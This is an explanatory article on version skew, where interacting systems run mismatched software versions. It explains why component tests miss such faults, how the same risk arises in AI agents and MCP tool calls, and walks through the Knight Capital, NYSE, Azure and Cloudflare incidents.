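# Version Skew Between Automated Systems as a Source of AI Incidents

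## What version skew is and why testing each component misses it

Version skew occurs when interacting software systems run versions that make different assumptions about each other. It arises because large services change piece by piece while they keep running. One program moves to a new release while the program it exchanges data with still runs the old one, and for seconds or months the two work together without agreeing on what their messages or shared records mean. The term is engineering jargon from Google and other large technology companies, and Industrial Empathy's *Version Skew*, an essay on web development, describes it as little used outside that circle. Kubernetes, a cluster-management system, uses the term officially in its *Version Skew Policy*, which limits how many releases apart its components may run.

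Automated systems act on data without a person in between, so this kind of disagreement can directly cause a wrong trade or a lost file. The same is true of AI agents, which are language models run in a loop with tools that let them take actions as well as write text.

### A shared yes/no flag

Suppose a web shop has an order program that records purchases and a shipping program that releases parcels, and the two share a yes/no field called "review". In version 1, "yes" means a staff member has cleared the order, so the shipping program sends the parcel. In version 2, "yes" means the order looks suspicious and still needs a person to clear it, so the shipping program holds the parcel.

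The developers give the new order program a suspicious purchase and check that it writes "yes". They give the new shipping program a "yes" and check that the parcel stays in the warehouse. Both tests pass, as they should. Then the new order program goes live an hour before the new shipping program.

| Order program | Shipping program | Suspicious order | Ordinary order |
|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | held | sent once cleared |
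| new | new | held | sent |
| new | old | sent | held |
| old | new | sent | held |

Upgrading in the other order does not help, as the last row shows. A component test runs one version of one system in isolation, so it never tests the combination in either failing row. The example is invented, but a reused flag also contributed to the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

### Rolling upgrades, full-stop upgrades and rollbacks

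Operators can upgrade the software of a large service in two ways. In a full-stop upgrade, they shut the whole service down and restart it on the new version. In a rolling upgrade, they replace the software machine by machine while the service keeps running. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, uses rolling upgrades to keep its services available, according to its *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. Rolling upgrades create a mixed-version period, during which old and new versions run side by side.

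That period can be long. Ajmani, Liskov and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Software Upgrades for Distributed Systems*, treated long stretches of "mixed mode" as something a large system has to tolerate. Meiklejohn (2019), in *Mixed-Cluster Versioning*, recalls a customer of the distributed database Riak who upgraded a 50-machine cluster one machine a day, which would take about seven weeks. Other Riak customers started the next upgrade before finishing the last one, and so ran three versions at once.

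A full-stop upgrade avoids running two versions at once, but data on disk survives the restart. *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a case in Mesos, a system that shares a cluster's machines among programs. The old version saved its state without an ID field that the new version always expected. When the new version tried to load that state, every worker machine went down, even though the two versions had never run at the same time.

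Rollback, the return of some or all machines to the previous version, is the usual remedy for a bad release, but skew can make it the wrong one. In an example from AWS, a release starts compressing the data it writes to disk, and the old version cannot read the compressed data. *Escaping Version Skew* (Ostrow, 2026), a talk by an OpenAI engineer, describes a deployment in which old and new machines shared a cache, a store of recently used data. New machines wrote entries that old machines could not parse, so all the errors appeared on the old version. Rolling back increased the errors because it put more machines on the old version while the bad entries were still in the cache.

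### Compatibility in two directions

Backward compatibility means that a new version can handle what an old version produces. Forward compatibility means that an old version can handle what a new version produces. Take a service that stores its records in the text format XML and wants to move to another, JSON. If the new version reads both formats and writes JSON, it is backward compatible, because the old records stay legible. It is not forward compatible, because a machine still on the old version cannot read what its upgraded neighbours write. (The terms are slippery. AWS, from whose article the example comes, calls a release "backwards compatible" when operators can roll it back without errors, which depends largely on forward compatibility in the usual sense.)

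Ostrow states both conditions as relations between sets. A schema is the definition of what data a system stores and how to read it. Write L(old) for the set of values that the old schema accepts and L(new) for the set that the new one accepts. Then:

- a new writer is safe for an old reader when L(new) ⊆ L(old);
- an old writer is safe for a new reader when L(old) ⊆ L(new).

Suppose an age field used to accept any whole number and the new schema requires at least 18. Old readers can accept everything the new version writes, but a new reader will reject a stored age of 15. During a rolling upgrade, old and new versions read each other's data at the same time, so a single schema used for both reading and writing is safe only if each version accepts everything the other can write. This means both versions must accept exactly the same set of values.

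Even that is not enough, because a check on the form of the data cannot detect a change in what the data mean. In the shop, both versions accept exactly the values "yes" and "no" and both relations hold, but the parcels still go astray.

Engineers distinguish two kinds of mismatch. In a syntax mismatch, one version cannot parse what the other wrote. Zhang and colleagues cite one from HDFS, a distributed file system, whose developers added a required field to a data format. During rolling upgrades, new machines raised errors when they did not find the field in data from old machines. In a semantic mismatch, one version parses what the other wrote but interprets it differently. Their example comes from Kafka, which passes streams of messages between programs. A client on version 0.11 sent a request to a server on version 2.1.0 and left the retention time at its default. The server parsed the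 request correctly, interpreted the default to mean that no expiry time was needed, and left that value empty. Older versions did not share this convention, and the system failed when the empty value was later used.

Two versions can conflict over an assumption that appears in no message. AWS describes two servers that send each other a signal, called a heartbeat, every five seconds and close the connection if none arrives in time. A developer changes one number, raising the interval to ten seconds. Until the upgrade is complete, old servers repeatedly close their connections to new ones because the heartbeats arrive too late.

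### Why the tests pass

Software teams test in layers. Google's *Testing for Reliability* describes unit tests of a single function or class, then integration tests of an assembled component, and then system tests of a whole server, end to end, before deployment. Testers commonly replace the real systems a component interacts with by stand-ins, such as a lightweight imitation of a database that behaves as the developers specify. In the web shop, the developers who changed the meaning of "yes" would also write the stand-in, so it would follow the new convention.

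The release test that Google describes probably runs a real server with a fake back end. In production, the server runs with a real back end whose team releases on its own schedule, and no earlier test has run that combination. The standard test framework for the distributed systems that Zhang and colleagues studied also runs its cases against one version at a time.

A realistic-looking test environment can also miss version skew. AWS recounts two changes that passed every test and then caused errors in production while old and new versions were running together. In one case, each service in the test environment had only one server, so an upgrade replaced the old version all at once. The other test environment had several servers, but the team upgraded them simultaneously to save time.

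*Fail through the Cracks* (Tang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2023) studies a wider class of failures than version skew, in which each system behaves correctly by its own specification and the fault lies in how they interact. In one Google outage, a monitor that was no longer registered reported a resource usage of zero for the company's user-ID system. The quota system treated zero as the expected load and cut the user-ID system's resources, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail. Zero was a valid number, so neither program had a reason to report an error.

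### Counting the combinations

The number of mixed-version combinations a team would have to test grows exponentially with the number of services. If each of five services can run its old or new version, there are 2^5 = 32 combinations. The usual tests cover the two uniform ones (all old and all new), and the other 30 are mixed. In general, n services have 2^n − 2 mixed combinations, so ten services have 1,022. If a third version is still in use, as in some Riak clusters, five services have 240.

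These figures are upper limits. If operators upgrade the five services one at a time in a fixed order, the system passes through only four mixed combinations, and a team can test all four. Production has to use the same order, because the five services can be upgraded in 120 different orders and a different order produces different combinations. AWS uses the same order in test and production. For changes to data formats, it generally upgrades the programs that read the data before those that write it, and reverses that order when rolling back.

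Stored data multiply the cases again. A shared store may hold records from the old version, the new version, or both, which turns 32 combinations into as many as 96. The usual tests still cover only two, in which each version works on records it wrote itself. A completed rollback can therefore fail even though every machine is back on software that worked last week, because the store now holds records from the new version. Some damage also outlasts the mixed period, since servers on two schema versions can corrupt a store they share. *Online, Asynchronous Schema Change in F1*, by Rae, Rollins and colleagues, shows this for a Google database.

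Testing these cases is also slow. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing tool that runs three scenarios for every pair of versions: a full-stop upgrade, a rolling upgrade, and a new machine joining an old cluster. A single upgrade can take tens of seconds or minutes, on systems that otherwise often handle hundreds of thousands of operations a second. N releases produce on the order of N² pairs to test, although Zhang and colleagues found that most of the failures they studied occur between neighbouring releases, which reduces the work considerably.

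### Faults that resemble version skew

A fresh installation distinguishes version skew from an ordinary bug in the new version. If a failure still occurs when every machine runs the new version and the store starts empty, it is a bug, whereas a failure caused by skew disappears. Zhang and colleagues use this test to exclude ordinary bugs from their study of upgrade failures. They also exclude failures caused by a changed setting without a software change. A wrong setting does harm even when every machine runs the same version and holds the same value, and the harm stops when someone corrects the value.

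Not every failure during an upgrade is a case of skew. In another HDFS case, the formats matched throughout, but a client waited 30 seconds for a storage machine to restart. That was plenty of time for an ordinary restart but too short for an upgrade, so the client treated the machine as broken and new data was stored without its second copy.

Some mismatches exist before any upgrade. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter because one subsystem used metric units and another used US customary units. Tang and colleagues classify the loss as a failure between systems, and component tests miss this kind of mismatch for the same reason they miss version skew. But the two subsystems had never used the same units, so there was no earlier pair of compatible versions to go back to.

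Settings can skew as well. Industrial Empathy points out that new configuration often reaches machines faster than new software does, so two systems on the same version may run with different settings. A feature flag, a switch developers use to turn a feature on for some requests, can cause the same problem if two services determine its value separately. One service may then treat the feature as launched while the other still hides it. It seems right to count these cases as version skew, since either value would work if both systems used it.

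### The parts of an AI agent that change separately

One AI agent is already a small collection of interacting systems. At least six of its parts can change without the others:

- The model is the trained network that reads text and proposes the next step. Its provider can replace it while everything around it stays as it was.
- The instructions, or prompt, set the model's task and limits. *Context Engineering* (2026) warns that a prompt that works very well on a large cloud model may give unpredictable results on a compact one.
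- Tool definitions are the names, descriptions and input formats by which the model learns to call outside programs. The program behind a definition is separate code, and in the coding agent of *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) the two are separate files.
- The protocol library implements an agent protocol, a shared message format such as MCP or A2A by which agents reach tools or other agents.
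- Stored memory carries notes from one session to the next, so today's model may be reading what an earlier model wrote under earlier instructions.
- Safety filters are separate checks, either fixed rules or further models, that block certain inputs, outputs or actions.

The harness is the code that ties these parts together, and according to *Phronix* (2026) it decides what the model sees at each step. With two versions of each part, a single agent has 64 possible combinations, and two agents working together have 4,096.

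Kim and Kang (2026), in *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, found a field whose default changed between releases of working software. GitHub's MCP server lets AI agents operate the code-hosting site, and one of its tools creates repositories. If a call omits the field "private", release 1.3 creates a public repository and release 1.4 a private one. A model that has read the newer definition can therefore correctly omit the field when the task calls for a private repository. Kim and Kang ran two old and two new copies of the server behind a device that sent each call to one of them at random, with a recorder in place of the real site. Whenever a call based on the new definition reached an old copy, the server requested a public repository, even though the call was valid under both releases.

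A handshake, in which two systems first exchange their versions and abilities, does not rule out version skew. In MCP, the handshake establishes which protocol revision the two sides share, but the ordinary tool call that follows does not identify which release's tool definition the model read.

An agent's stored memory also has to be upgraded when its software changes. *Agent Team Work Zone* (2026) describes a persistent workspace for teams of coding agents. The workspace relies on a migration script in each release to carry the stored files forward. Two early releases in a row shipped without their scripts, which broke the chain of upgrades.

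Developers often track versions of individual parts, but less often record the whole combination. *AgentOrchestra* (2025) maintains separate version histories for tools, agents, prompts and memory, and the customer-support agent in *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn* (2026) can return to an earlier prompt or retrieval setting if a new one fails its checks. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessada-Vial (2026) compared five commercial and open-source platforms for running such systems. All five keep versions of prompts, but none offers a fixed record of the complete configuration or of the dependencies between its parts.

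## Official findings on trading failures: Knight Capital in 2012 and the New York Stock Exchange in 2015

On August 1, 2012, the US stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after one of its eight order-routing servers, still running old software, interpreted a reused flag in its old sense, as in the web shop example. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, described the failure in a 2013 enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

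On July 8, 2015, a new software release on one part of the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) system could not communicate properly with the gateways through which customers connect, and by late morning the exchange had suspended trading. A later SEC order also covers that day, but its charge did not concern software versions.

### Parent orders, child orders and an unused function

Knight's order router, SMARS, passed customers' orders to exchanges. For each incoming order, which the SEC calls a parent order, it looked for places where the shares were available and sent out one or more child orders. A router like this has to count the shares already bought. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and three child orders have already bought them, a fourth buys shares that nobody asked for, and the broker is left holding them.

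Power Peg was an old function of the router. It used a counter to add up the shares as child orders were executed, and it stopped when the total reached the size of the parent order. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers, where a flag in an order could still start it. In 2005 its developers moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code so that another application could use it. This disconnected the counter from Power Peg, which they did not retest. The defect did no harm for seven years because nobody was using Power Peg.

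In 2012 the NYSE was about to open its Retail Liquidity Program for small investors' orders. Knight's developers wrote new router code for the program and reused Power Peg's flag. In the new code, "yes" meant the order belonged to the new program. The same release was meant to delete Power Peg, so the flag's old meaning would disappear once every server had the new code.

Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. Flagged orders would presumably not arrive until the program opened on August 1. The sequence was sensible, and it is the readers-first order that AWS uses. But a Knight technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody noticed. The firm had no written rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

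### Forty-five minutes on August 1, 2012

When the market opened at 9:30 a.m., the seven upgraded servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag still had its old meaning and started Power Peg, which no longer had a counter to stop it. For each parent order that arrived, this server sent child orders in rapid succession, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not send this information to the router.

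In about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to 4 million executions, or about 19,000 per parent order, for more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 of the stocks. In the other 74, it had sold about $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent, so other investors paid or received prices distorted by the faulty orders.

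This was a semantic mismatch between a new writer and an old reader. Both versions accepted the same two values, so the router had no parsing error to report. The child orders were also valid, so the exchanges executed them.

### The unread e-mails and the rollback

The first warning came at about 8:01 a.m., an hour and a half before the market opened. As the router processed orders for the new program that customers wanted to trade in the early session, an internal system began to e-mail a group of staff about an error it described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the opening. If the release had been complete, no server would have contained Power Peg, so a single message was enough to show that something was wrong. But Knight had not designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. Staff also did not use them to diagnose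 the problem after the market opened.

Knight's technicians then looked for the fault while the router stayed connected to the market. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. This put Power Peg back on those servers, which began to treat flagged orders as the eighth had. All eight servers now ran the same version, but version skew remained between the router and the systems that sent it orders, which still used the flag in its new sense. Rolling back only the router had spread the fault from one server to eight. A safe rollback would have reversed the order of the upgrade, stopping the flagged orders before removing the new code.

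John Allspaw, a web operations engineer, argued in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), an essay on his blog Kitchen Soap, that most engineers would try returning to the last working version after a bad release, as Knight's technicians did. He also asked whether the recipients of the 97 e-mails had seen such messages before and had any reason to trust them. The SEC did not address either point.

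### What each test or control would have caught

Seven servers ran the new code in the live market that morning and handled their orders correctly, so testing that code alone would not have revealed the fault. To expose it, a tester would have had to send a flagged order to a server running the old version. Knight's developers had little reason to try this, since they planned to update every server before any flagged orders arrived.

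The SEC pointed out that retesting Power Peg in 2005 could have revealed the disconnected counter. Fixing the counter would have reduced the damage more than the chance of an accident, because the eighth server would still have run the wrong function but would have stopped sending orders once each parent order was filled. Deleting Power Peg in 2003 would have been better, since the flag could not then have started it on the eighth server.

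A second reviewer is the least expensive item on the list and the only one aimed at the version skew itself. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have found the missed server and averted the event. How well that check worked would have depended on what the technician saw. Kitchen Soap raises the question of what made him confident that all eight servers had the new code. If a deployment tool had reported success, a reviewer reading the same report would also have been misled. A program that compares the installed version on every server does not rely on that report.

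Comparing the orders that left the router with those that entered it would have caught the fault without any knowledge of versions. For a parent order of Q shares, the rule is

shares already traded + shares in open child orders ≤ Q.

The eighth server broke this rule with its first surplus child order. By the end, the 212 parent orders, which the SEC describes as small retail orders, had produced an average of 1.9 million traded shares each. Knight checked orders for errors before they reached the router but had no adequate check on the orders the router sent out. One control kept order prices within 9.5 percent of the best market price, but it did not cover orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, and all 212 were such orders.

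A firm-wide capital limit would have contained the loss even if no one had identified its cause. The surplus shares collected in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a parent order. The account had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions in 45 minutes, an average of roughly $2.5 million a second, so the account would have passed its limit almost at once. At that rate, even an enforced limit of, say, $100 million would have stopped the router in under a minute. If losses had scaled with the size of the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million. This estimate is rough because the rate must have varied, and the rollback probably raised it.

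Knight's senior staff saw the positions build up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool showed trades only after the fact, did not display the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight already had a control that automatically shut down trading when losses passed a limit, but only for certain strategies in one of its trading groups. It had not connected a similar control to the router.

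### Was the cause skew or missing controls?

The SEC charged Knight with inadequate controls in its first case under the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which it had adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010). The rule requires brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar trading venue to have controls reasonably designed to block orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and duplicates sent in error. Brokers must also document these controls and review them regularly, and their chief executives must certify them every year. The SEC interpreted the rule's general clause as also covering the orderly deployment of new code. Knight agreed to pay $12 million and hire an independent consultant, according to the SEC's press release (2013).

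One can therefore argue that the skew was incidental. Nothing stood between the router and the market, so any serious bug in the router could have done the same damage. A reader who signed as JC made this case in a comment on the Kitchen Soap essay. The SEC, he wrote, had prescribed exactly the controls that would have prevented such a disaster, years in advance, and order routers need an independent gateway that can limit the harm when good software practice fails. (Allspaw replied that the rule is far from exact, since it asks for "appropriate" limits and ten trading firms would give ten different answers.)

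In October 2011, after a weekend test of its recovery systems, one of Knight Capital's trading desks kept using the test data when the market opened on Monday. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC's account of the event describes no version mismatch. Knight changed that one system but did not consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

But the missing controls alone did not cause the faulty orders. The SEC dated Knight's violations from July 2011, and the firm traded for more than a year after that before the router failed. The router failed on August 1, when flagged orders began to reach a server on the old version. The skew explains why faulty orders went out and why testing the new code could not have prevented them. The missing counter and the missing limits explain why the loss was so large. All three seem to be causes, since removing any one of them would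 have prevented the loss or made it much smaller.

At a firm that compared outgoing with incoming orders, the same failure to update one server would have caused a minor incident, and the SEC would have had no reason to write about it. Knight's case is strong evidence that version skew can start a very large loss in an automated system without effective limits, but it doesn't establish how often this happens.

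### What a settled order can establish

Allspaw mainly objects to people reading the SEC's order as a post-mortem. A post-mortem is meant to explain why each step made sense to the people who took it, whereas an enforcement order compares a firm's conduct with the rules. In his view, the order's many statements about what Knight failed to do or could have done describe events that did not happen and rely on hindsight. He also doubts that words like "reasonably designed" have a stable meaning, because a control tends to look reasonable until an accident occurs. He suggests that people would judge the same precautions more kindly if Knight had lost $1,000.

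These objections concern the SEC's verdict more than its account of the mechanism. Allspaw does not dispute the SEC's factual claims about the flag, the missed server, the moved counter, or the numbers of orders and shares. The gaps in the account are a bigger problem for anyone studying version skew. The SEC did not explain why Knight's developers reused an old flag instead of creating a new one. It did not say when the rollback happened or separate the orders that went wrong before it from those that went wrong after it, so nobody can calculate how much the rollback added to the loss. It also did not describe how Knight finally stopped the orders. An independent accident investigator might have asked about these gaps, but Allspaw points out that electronic trading has no equivalent of US aviation's National Transportation Safety Board.

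The order is also a settlement, in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. From 1972, the SEC's policy was to settle only with parties who agreed not to deny its allegations in public (Troutman Pepper Locke, *SEC Formally Rescinds ‘No Deny’ Settlement Policy*, 2026). Knight's public silence after 2013 is therefore weak evidence that it agreed with the findings. The SEC dropped the policy in May 2026, in its *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions*, and will not enforce the old promises, so firms that settled earlier can now dispute the findings against them.

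Summaries of the SEC's administrative order against Knight are less reliable than the document itself. The SEC's press release mentions more than 4 million orders, but the administrative order refers to millions of orders and 4 million executions. Many retellings give the press release's version.

### The New York Stock Exchange halt of July 8, 2015

The NYSE divides its listed stocks among trading units, the systems that match buyers with sellers, and customers reach these units through gateways. On the evening of July 7, 2015, the exchange began installing a new software release to prepare for an industry-wide test on July 11. The test covered a new timestamp requirement for the data that exchanges send to the Securities Information Processor (SIP), which merges quotes from all US exchanges into one feed. As usual, the NYSE installed the release on one trading unit first, an approach engineers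 call a canary release. Finextra's *Nyse blames bungled software update for outage* includes the exchange's full account.

The precaution worked at first, because the NYSE found the version skew on a single unit two hours before the market opened. When customers began to connect after 7 a.m. on Wednesday, their gateways had trouble communicating with the upgraded unit, and staff found that the gateways lacked a configuration compatible with the new release. Staff updated the gateways to what the exchange calls the correct version, and trading opened normally at 9:30. But the update caused further communication problems between gateways and trading units, which appeared mid-morning.

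The exchange had told traders that the gateway problems were over as of 10:37 a.m., according to Lorenzetti (2015), who covered the halt for Fortune. The SEC's findings, in *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2018), take up the story eight minutes later:

- At about 10:45, internal monitors began to issue alerts about lost connections between gateways and trading units.
- At 10:51, other trading venues began to declare "self-help", which means that they would stop honouring the exchange's quotes, or stopped sending it orders.
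- By 11:07, senior operations staff believed that the problem was persistent.
- By 11:14, 22 of the 25 primary trading units had lost connections to some gateways.
- At about 11:17, management met on a conference call to discuss a suspension.
- At about 11:27, the exchange's president ordered a full halt, which took effect at 11:32.

The halt also covered NYSE MKT, a smaller sister exchange ("American" in the SEC's order). Staff cancelled all open orders, restarted every gateway and switched to backup trading units. NYSE MKT listings resumed trading at 3:05 p.m. and NYSE listings at 3:10, in time for the closing auctions.

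It is less clear whether the second wave of trouble also came from version skew. The release was on one trading unit, while the gateway update affected connections to nearly all of them. If the other units were still on the old release, the updated gateways were connecting to outdated units, which would be expected to cause widespread failures. But an ordinary bug in the gateway update would have looked the same from outside, and the exchange did not describe the mechanism. SC Media's *NYSE provides additional info on recent trade-halting 'configuration issue'* and a second article by Lorenzetti, *NYSE explains why it went down Wednesday* (2015), do not settle the question because both repeat the exchange's own explanation.

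The SEC's charge for that day concerned how the NYSE labelled its quotes, and its order does not discuss the release. Exchanges attach a code to each quote, and "R" means that the quote is automated, so a computer can trade against it immediately. US rules protect automated quotes by barring other venues from trading at a worse price while a better protected quote is available. (In June 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish this protection, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).) The NYSE kept sending "R" for stocks whose quotes many customers could no longer reach. The SEC called this a negligent misrepresentation, although it put the exchanges' revenue from the mislabelled period at about $9,000. The $14 million penalty covered this and several unrelated episodes from five investigations, according to the SEC's *NYSE to Pay $14 Million Penalty for Multiple Violations* (2018).

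### Silent and visible mismatches compared

| | Knight, 2012 | NYSE, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Which systems disagreed | Incoming orders and one router server, over the meaning of a flag | Customer gateways and one trading unit, over configuration |
| What happened in the mismatch | The server sent valid but unwanted orders | Connections failed |
| First repair | Staff removed the new code from seven servers | Staff updated the gateways |
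| Result of the repair | The fault spread to those seven servers | New connection failures appeared in mid-morning |
| Time until the system stopped | About 45 minutes | 47 minutes from the first mid-morning alerts |
| Main consequence | A loss of over $460 million | A halt of 3 hours and 38 minutes |

The NYSE's staff received far clearer signals than Knight's, but the two firms took almost the same time to stop. In the meantime, the NYSE did less business as its connections failed, because a failed connection stops a transaction, while Knight's router kept trading more, at a cost of about $10 million a minute.

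Because the NYSE failure was visible, outsiders also responded to it. Members of the exchange called to report trouble, and other venues protected themselves within six minutes of the first alert. In contrast, nobody outside Knight could have recognised its orders as mistakes from their form alone. Even at the NYSE, though, part of the failure was hidden. Monitors showed staff that connections were failing, but the "R" codes sent to other firms' computers still marked the quotes as normal.

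In both incidents, the first repair made the problem worse, but for different reasons. Knight's staff misjudged which systems were mismatched. The NYSE's staff seem to have diagnosed the early-morning mismatch correctly, but their fix affected many more connections than the original fault had. Two cases are too few to establish a general rule, but both support treating a repair made while versions are mixed as another release, with its own risks.

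The two firms also differed in how ready they were to stop. The SEC found that Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. The NYSE had incident procedures and a president who was willing to use them. The day after the halt, Allspaw and three colleagues sent The New York Times a letter calling it a success that everyone should celebrate (Allspaw, 2019). The newspaper instead ran a piece arguing that the halt was unnecessary for an ordinary glitch. The SEC, by contrast, later criticised the exchanges for failing, for much of the 47 minutes, to relabel the affected quotes or suspend trading in those stocks.

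Stopping trading did comparatively little harm in the NYSE's case because its stocks kept trading elsewhere, as the SEC's chair, White (2015), confirmed in her *Statement on NYSE* that day. An emergency stop can also go wrong. On March 31, 2015, after a software loop, staff at NYSE Arca, another sister exchange, tried to suspend trading in 134 securities on their own exchange. They followed the wrong procedure in their manual and stopped trading in those securities on every US exchange for about 20 minutes.

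### Regulation SCI and the missed auctions of 2023

The market access rule applies to brokers. Exchanges fall under Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity (Regulation SCI), which the SEC adopted in 2014. It requires them to have written policies reasonably designed to keep their systems reliable and secure, to monitor those systems for disruptions, and to maintain backup plans. The SEC brought its first charge under the regulation in the 2018 order. The charge concerned disaster planning, not the 2015 halt, which happened four months before the relevant provisions took effect in November 2015. From then until November 2016, the NYSE and its sister exchange planned to rely on Arca's backup systems in a large-scale disaster, a plan the SEC judged inadequate.

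A newer case under the regulation is closer to Knight's. In *In the Matter of New York Stock Exchange LLC* (2026), the SEC found that on January 24, 2023, the NYSE opened trading in 2,824 of its 3,421 listed securities without holding the opening auctions that set their first prices. The SEC describes a semantic mismatch over a flag that one program set and another read, but no difference between software versions.

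The night before, staff had switched on the backup trading system for maintenance. When they tried to shut it down, they sent the commands to the main system, which was already off. An automatic check failed, partly because the backup was still running, but staff attributed the failure to unfinished maintenance and marked the check as passed. Overnight the backup connected to the SIP and sent leftover quotes with a price and quantity of zero. Another NYSE program read these from the SIP's feed and flagged the 2,824 securities as already quoted that day. The main system treated the flagged securities as if their auction was over. This is normally correct, because the NYSE sends its first quote for a stock only after the auction.

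Alerts about conflicting market data led staff to realise that the backup was running, and at 1:48 a.m. they shut it down and restarted the main system. The restart cleared the main system's memory, but the other program had stored the flags and supplied them again as soon as the two reconnected. Bad cache entries survived a rollback in the same way in the OpenAI deployment that Ostrow described. At 9:48 a.m., 18 minutes after the faulty opening, the NYSE announced that all systems were operational. Staff had been monitoring whether each security was open for trading, and all of them were, so they did not realise that auctions were missing until about 10:09, when they investigated trading pauses in 84 securities.

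The NYSE and other exchanges eventually cancelled more than 4,000 trades. The NYSE paid its members over $5.77 million for their losses and paid a $9 million penalty. The SEC charged the exchange under Regulation SCI with having no written procedure for checking whether its auctions had taken place. The exchange has since added that check and reprogrammed the main system to keep its own record of completed auctions instead of inferring them from published quotes.

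## Post-mortems from cloud services and blockchains

The trading failures became public mainly through a regulator, whereas the fullest account of a cloud or blockchain failure usually comes from a post-mortem that its operators or developers choose to publish. According to such post-mortems, mismatched versions contributed to a Microsoft cloud outage in 2012, a Cloudflare outage in 2025, and splits in the Bitcoin and Ethereum blockchains in 2013 and 2020. CrowdStrike's crash of July 2024 is a less clear case because the mismatch behind it was older than the update that exposed it.

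### Microsoft's leap-day repair, 2012

Microsoft's cloud platform, then called Windows Azure, had two outages in a row on February 29, 2012, and only the second involved version skew. The first came from an ordinary bug in the guest agent, a small program that ran on each virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents). The agent created an encryption certificate valid for one year and calculated the expiry date by adding one to the year. On that day the result was February 29, 2013, which does not exist, so the agent stopped and new virtual machines failed. Both the old and new versions of the agent had the bug, according to Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th, 2012* (2012).

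Many of Azure's clusters, each made up of about 1,000 servers, were in the middle of a rolling upgrade at the time. Most had finished or nearly finished, and Microsoft repaired them with a corrected agent. In the seven that had only just started, engineers decided to return to the previous version of the host agent, the program on each server that manages its virtual machines, and pair it with a corrected copy of the old guest agent. But the package they built for the old host agent contained a networking plugin that was written for the new host agent and was incompatible with the old one.

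The engineers had tested the old host agent on one server. The virtual machines started and seemed healthy, but nobody checked whether they could reach the network. An ordinary update takes many hours because Microsoft limits how much of a customer's application it interrupts at once. Confident in their test, the engineers skipped this procedure and updated every server in the seven clusters simultaneously at 2:47 a.m. Pacific time. Every virtual machine there lost its network connection, including those the leap-day bug had not affected. Access Control and Service Bus had machines in those clusters, so applications that depended on these services were affected too.

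After a test that included the network, Microsoft sent a corrected package at 5:40 a.m., again to all servers at once. The clusters were largely working by 8 a.m., but the repeated changes had corrupted the state of some servers, and staff repaired them by hand until early the next morning. Microsoft gave all customers of four services a 33% credit for the month, whether or not the outage had affected them.

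Updating all servers at once normally avoids a mixed-version period, but it did not help here because the mismatched parts were in the same package, so every server received both. Knight's rollback at least restored code that had once worked. Microsoft's rollback created a combination that had probably never run outside one test server, and the test there did not check the plugin's only function.

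### How unwritten behaviour becomes a dependency

Programs often come to depend on behaviour that no document promises. A developer's code may work only because another program it uses happens to behave in a certain way. Tests do not reveal this, since they run while the behaviour still holds. The other program's developers never promised the behaviour, so they have no reason to expect trouble when they change it.

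The outage on November 18, 2025 at Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for other websites, involved a machine-learning model that one of its products uses to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a file listing its features, which are the traits of a request it uses to make the estimate. Every five minutes, a query to a database cluster generated this file from the list of columns in a certain table. The query did not need to specify which of the cluster's databases to use, because the account that ran it could see the column lists of only one.

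At 11:05 UTC, as Cloudflare (2025) explained, its engineers made a change that let accounts also see the column lists of a second, underlying database. The aim was to control permissions more precisely, and nothing was wrong with the change in itself. But the query now returned the columns from both databases, and the feature file grew beyond the 200 features for which Cloudflare's proxy had reserved memory. The proxy is the program through which all customer traffic passes, and its newer version crashed. (The published figures do not quite fit together. The model used about 60 features, and a file that merely doubled would have had about 120.)

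In this case, the database changed but the query was not updated to match. Once every database server had the change, the file was bad every time, so the failure did not require a mixture of old and new servers. But the gradual rollout made the fault harder to recognise. While only some servers had the change, each run of the query could produce a good or a bad file, so Cloudflare's whole network failed, recovered and failed again. Engineers suspected an attack, partly because the company's status page, which another provider hosts, happened to go down at the same time.

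Cloudflare was also moving its customers from an old proxy to a new one, and the bad file affected the two differently. Customers on the new proxy saw error pages. The old proxy kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked bots by score would have turned away many real visitors. Engineers halted the generation of new files, inserted an earlier good one and restarted the proxy. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019. Its planned fixes include checking the configuration files it generates as strictly as those from users.

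### Is CrowdStrike's crash a case of version skew?

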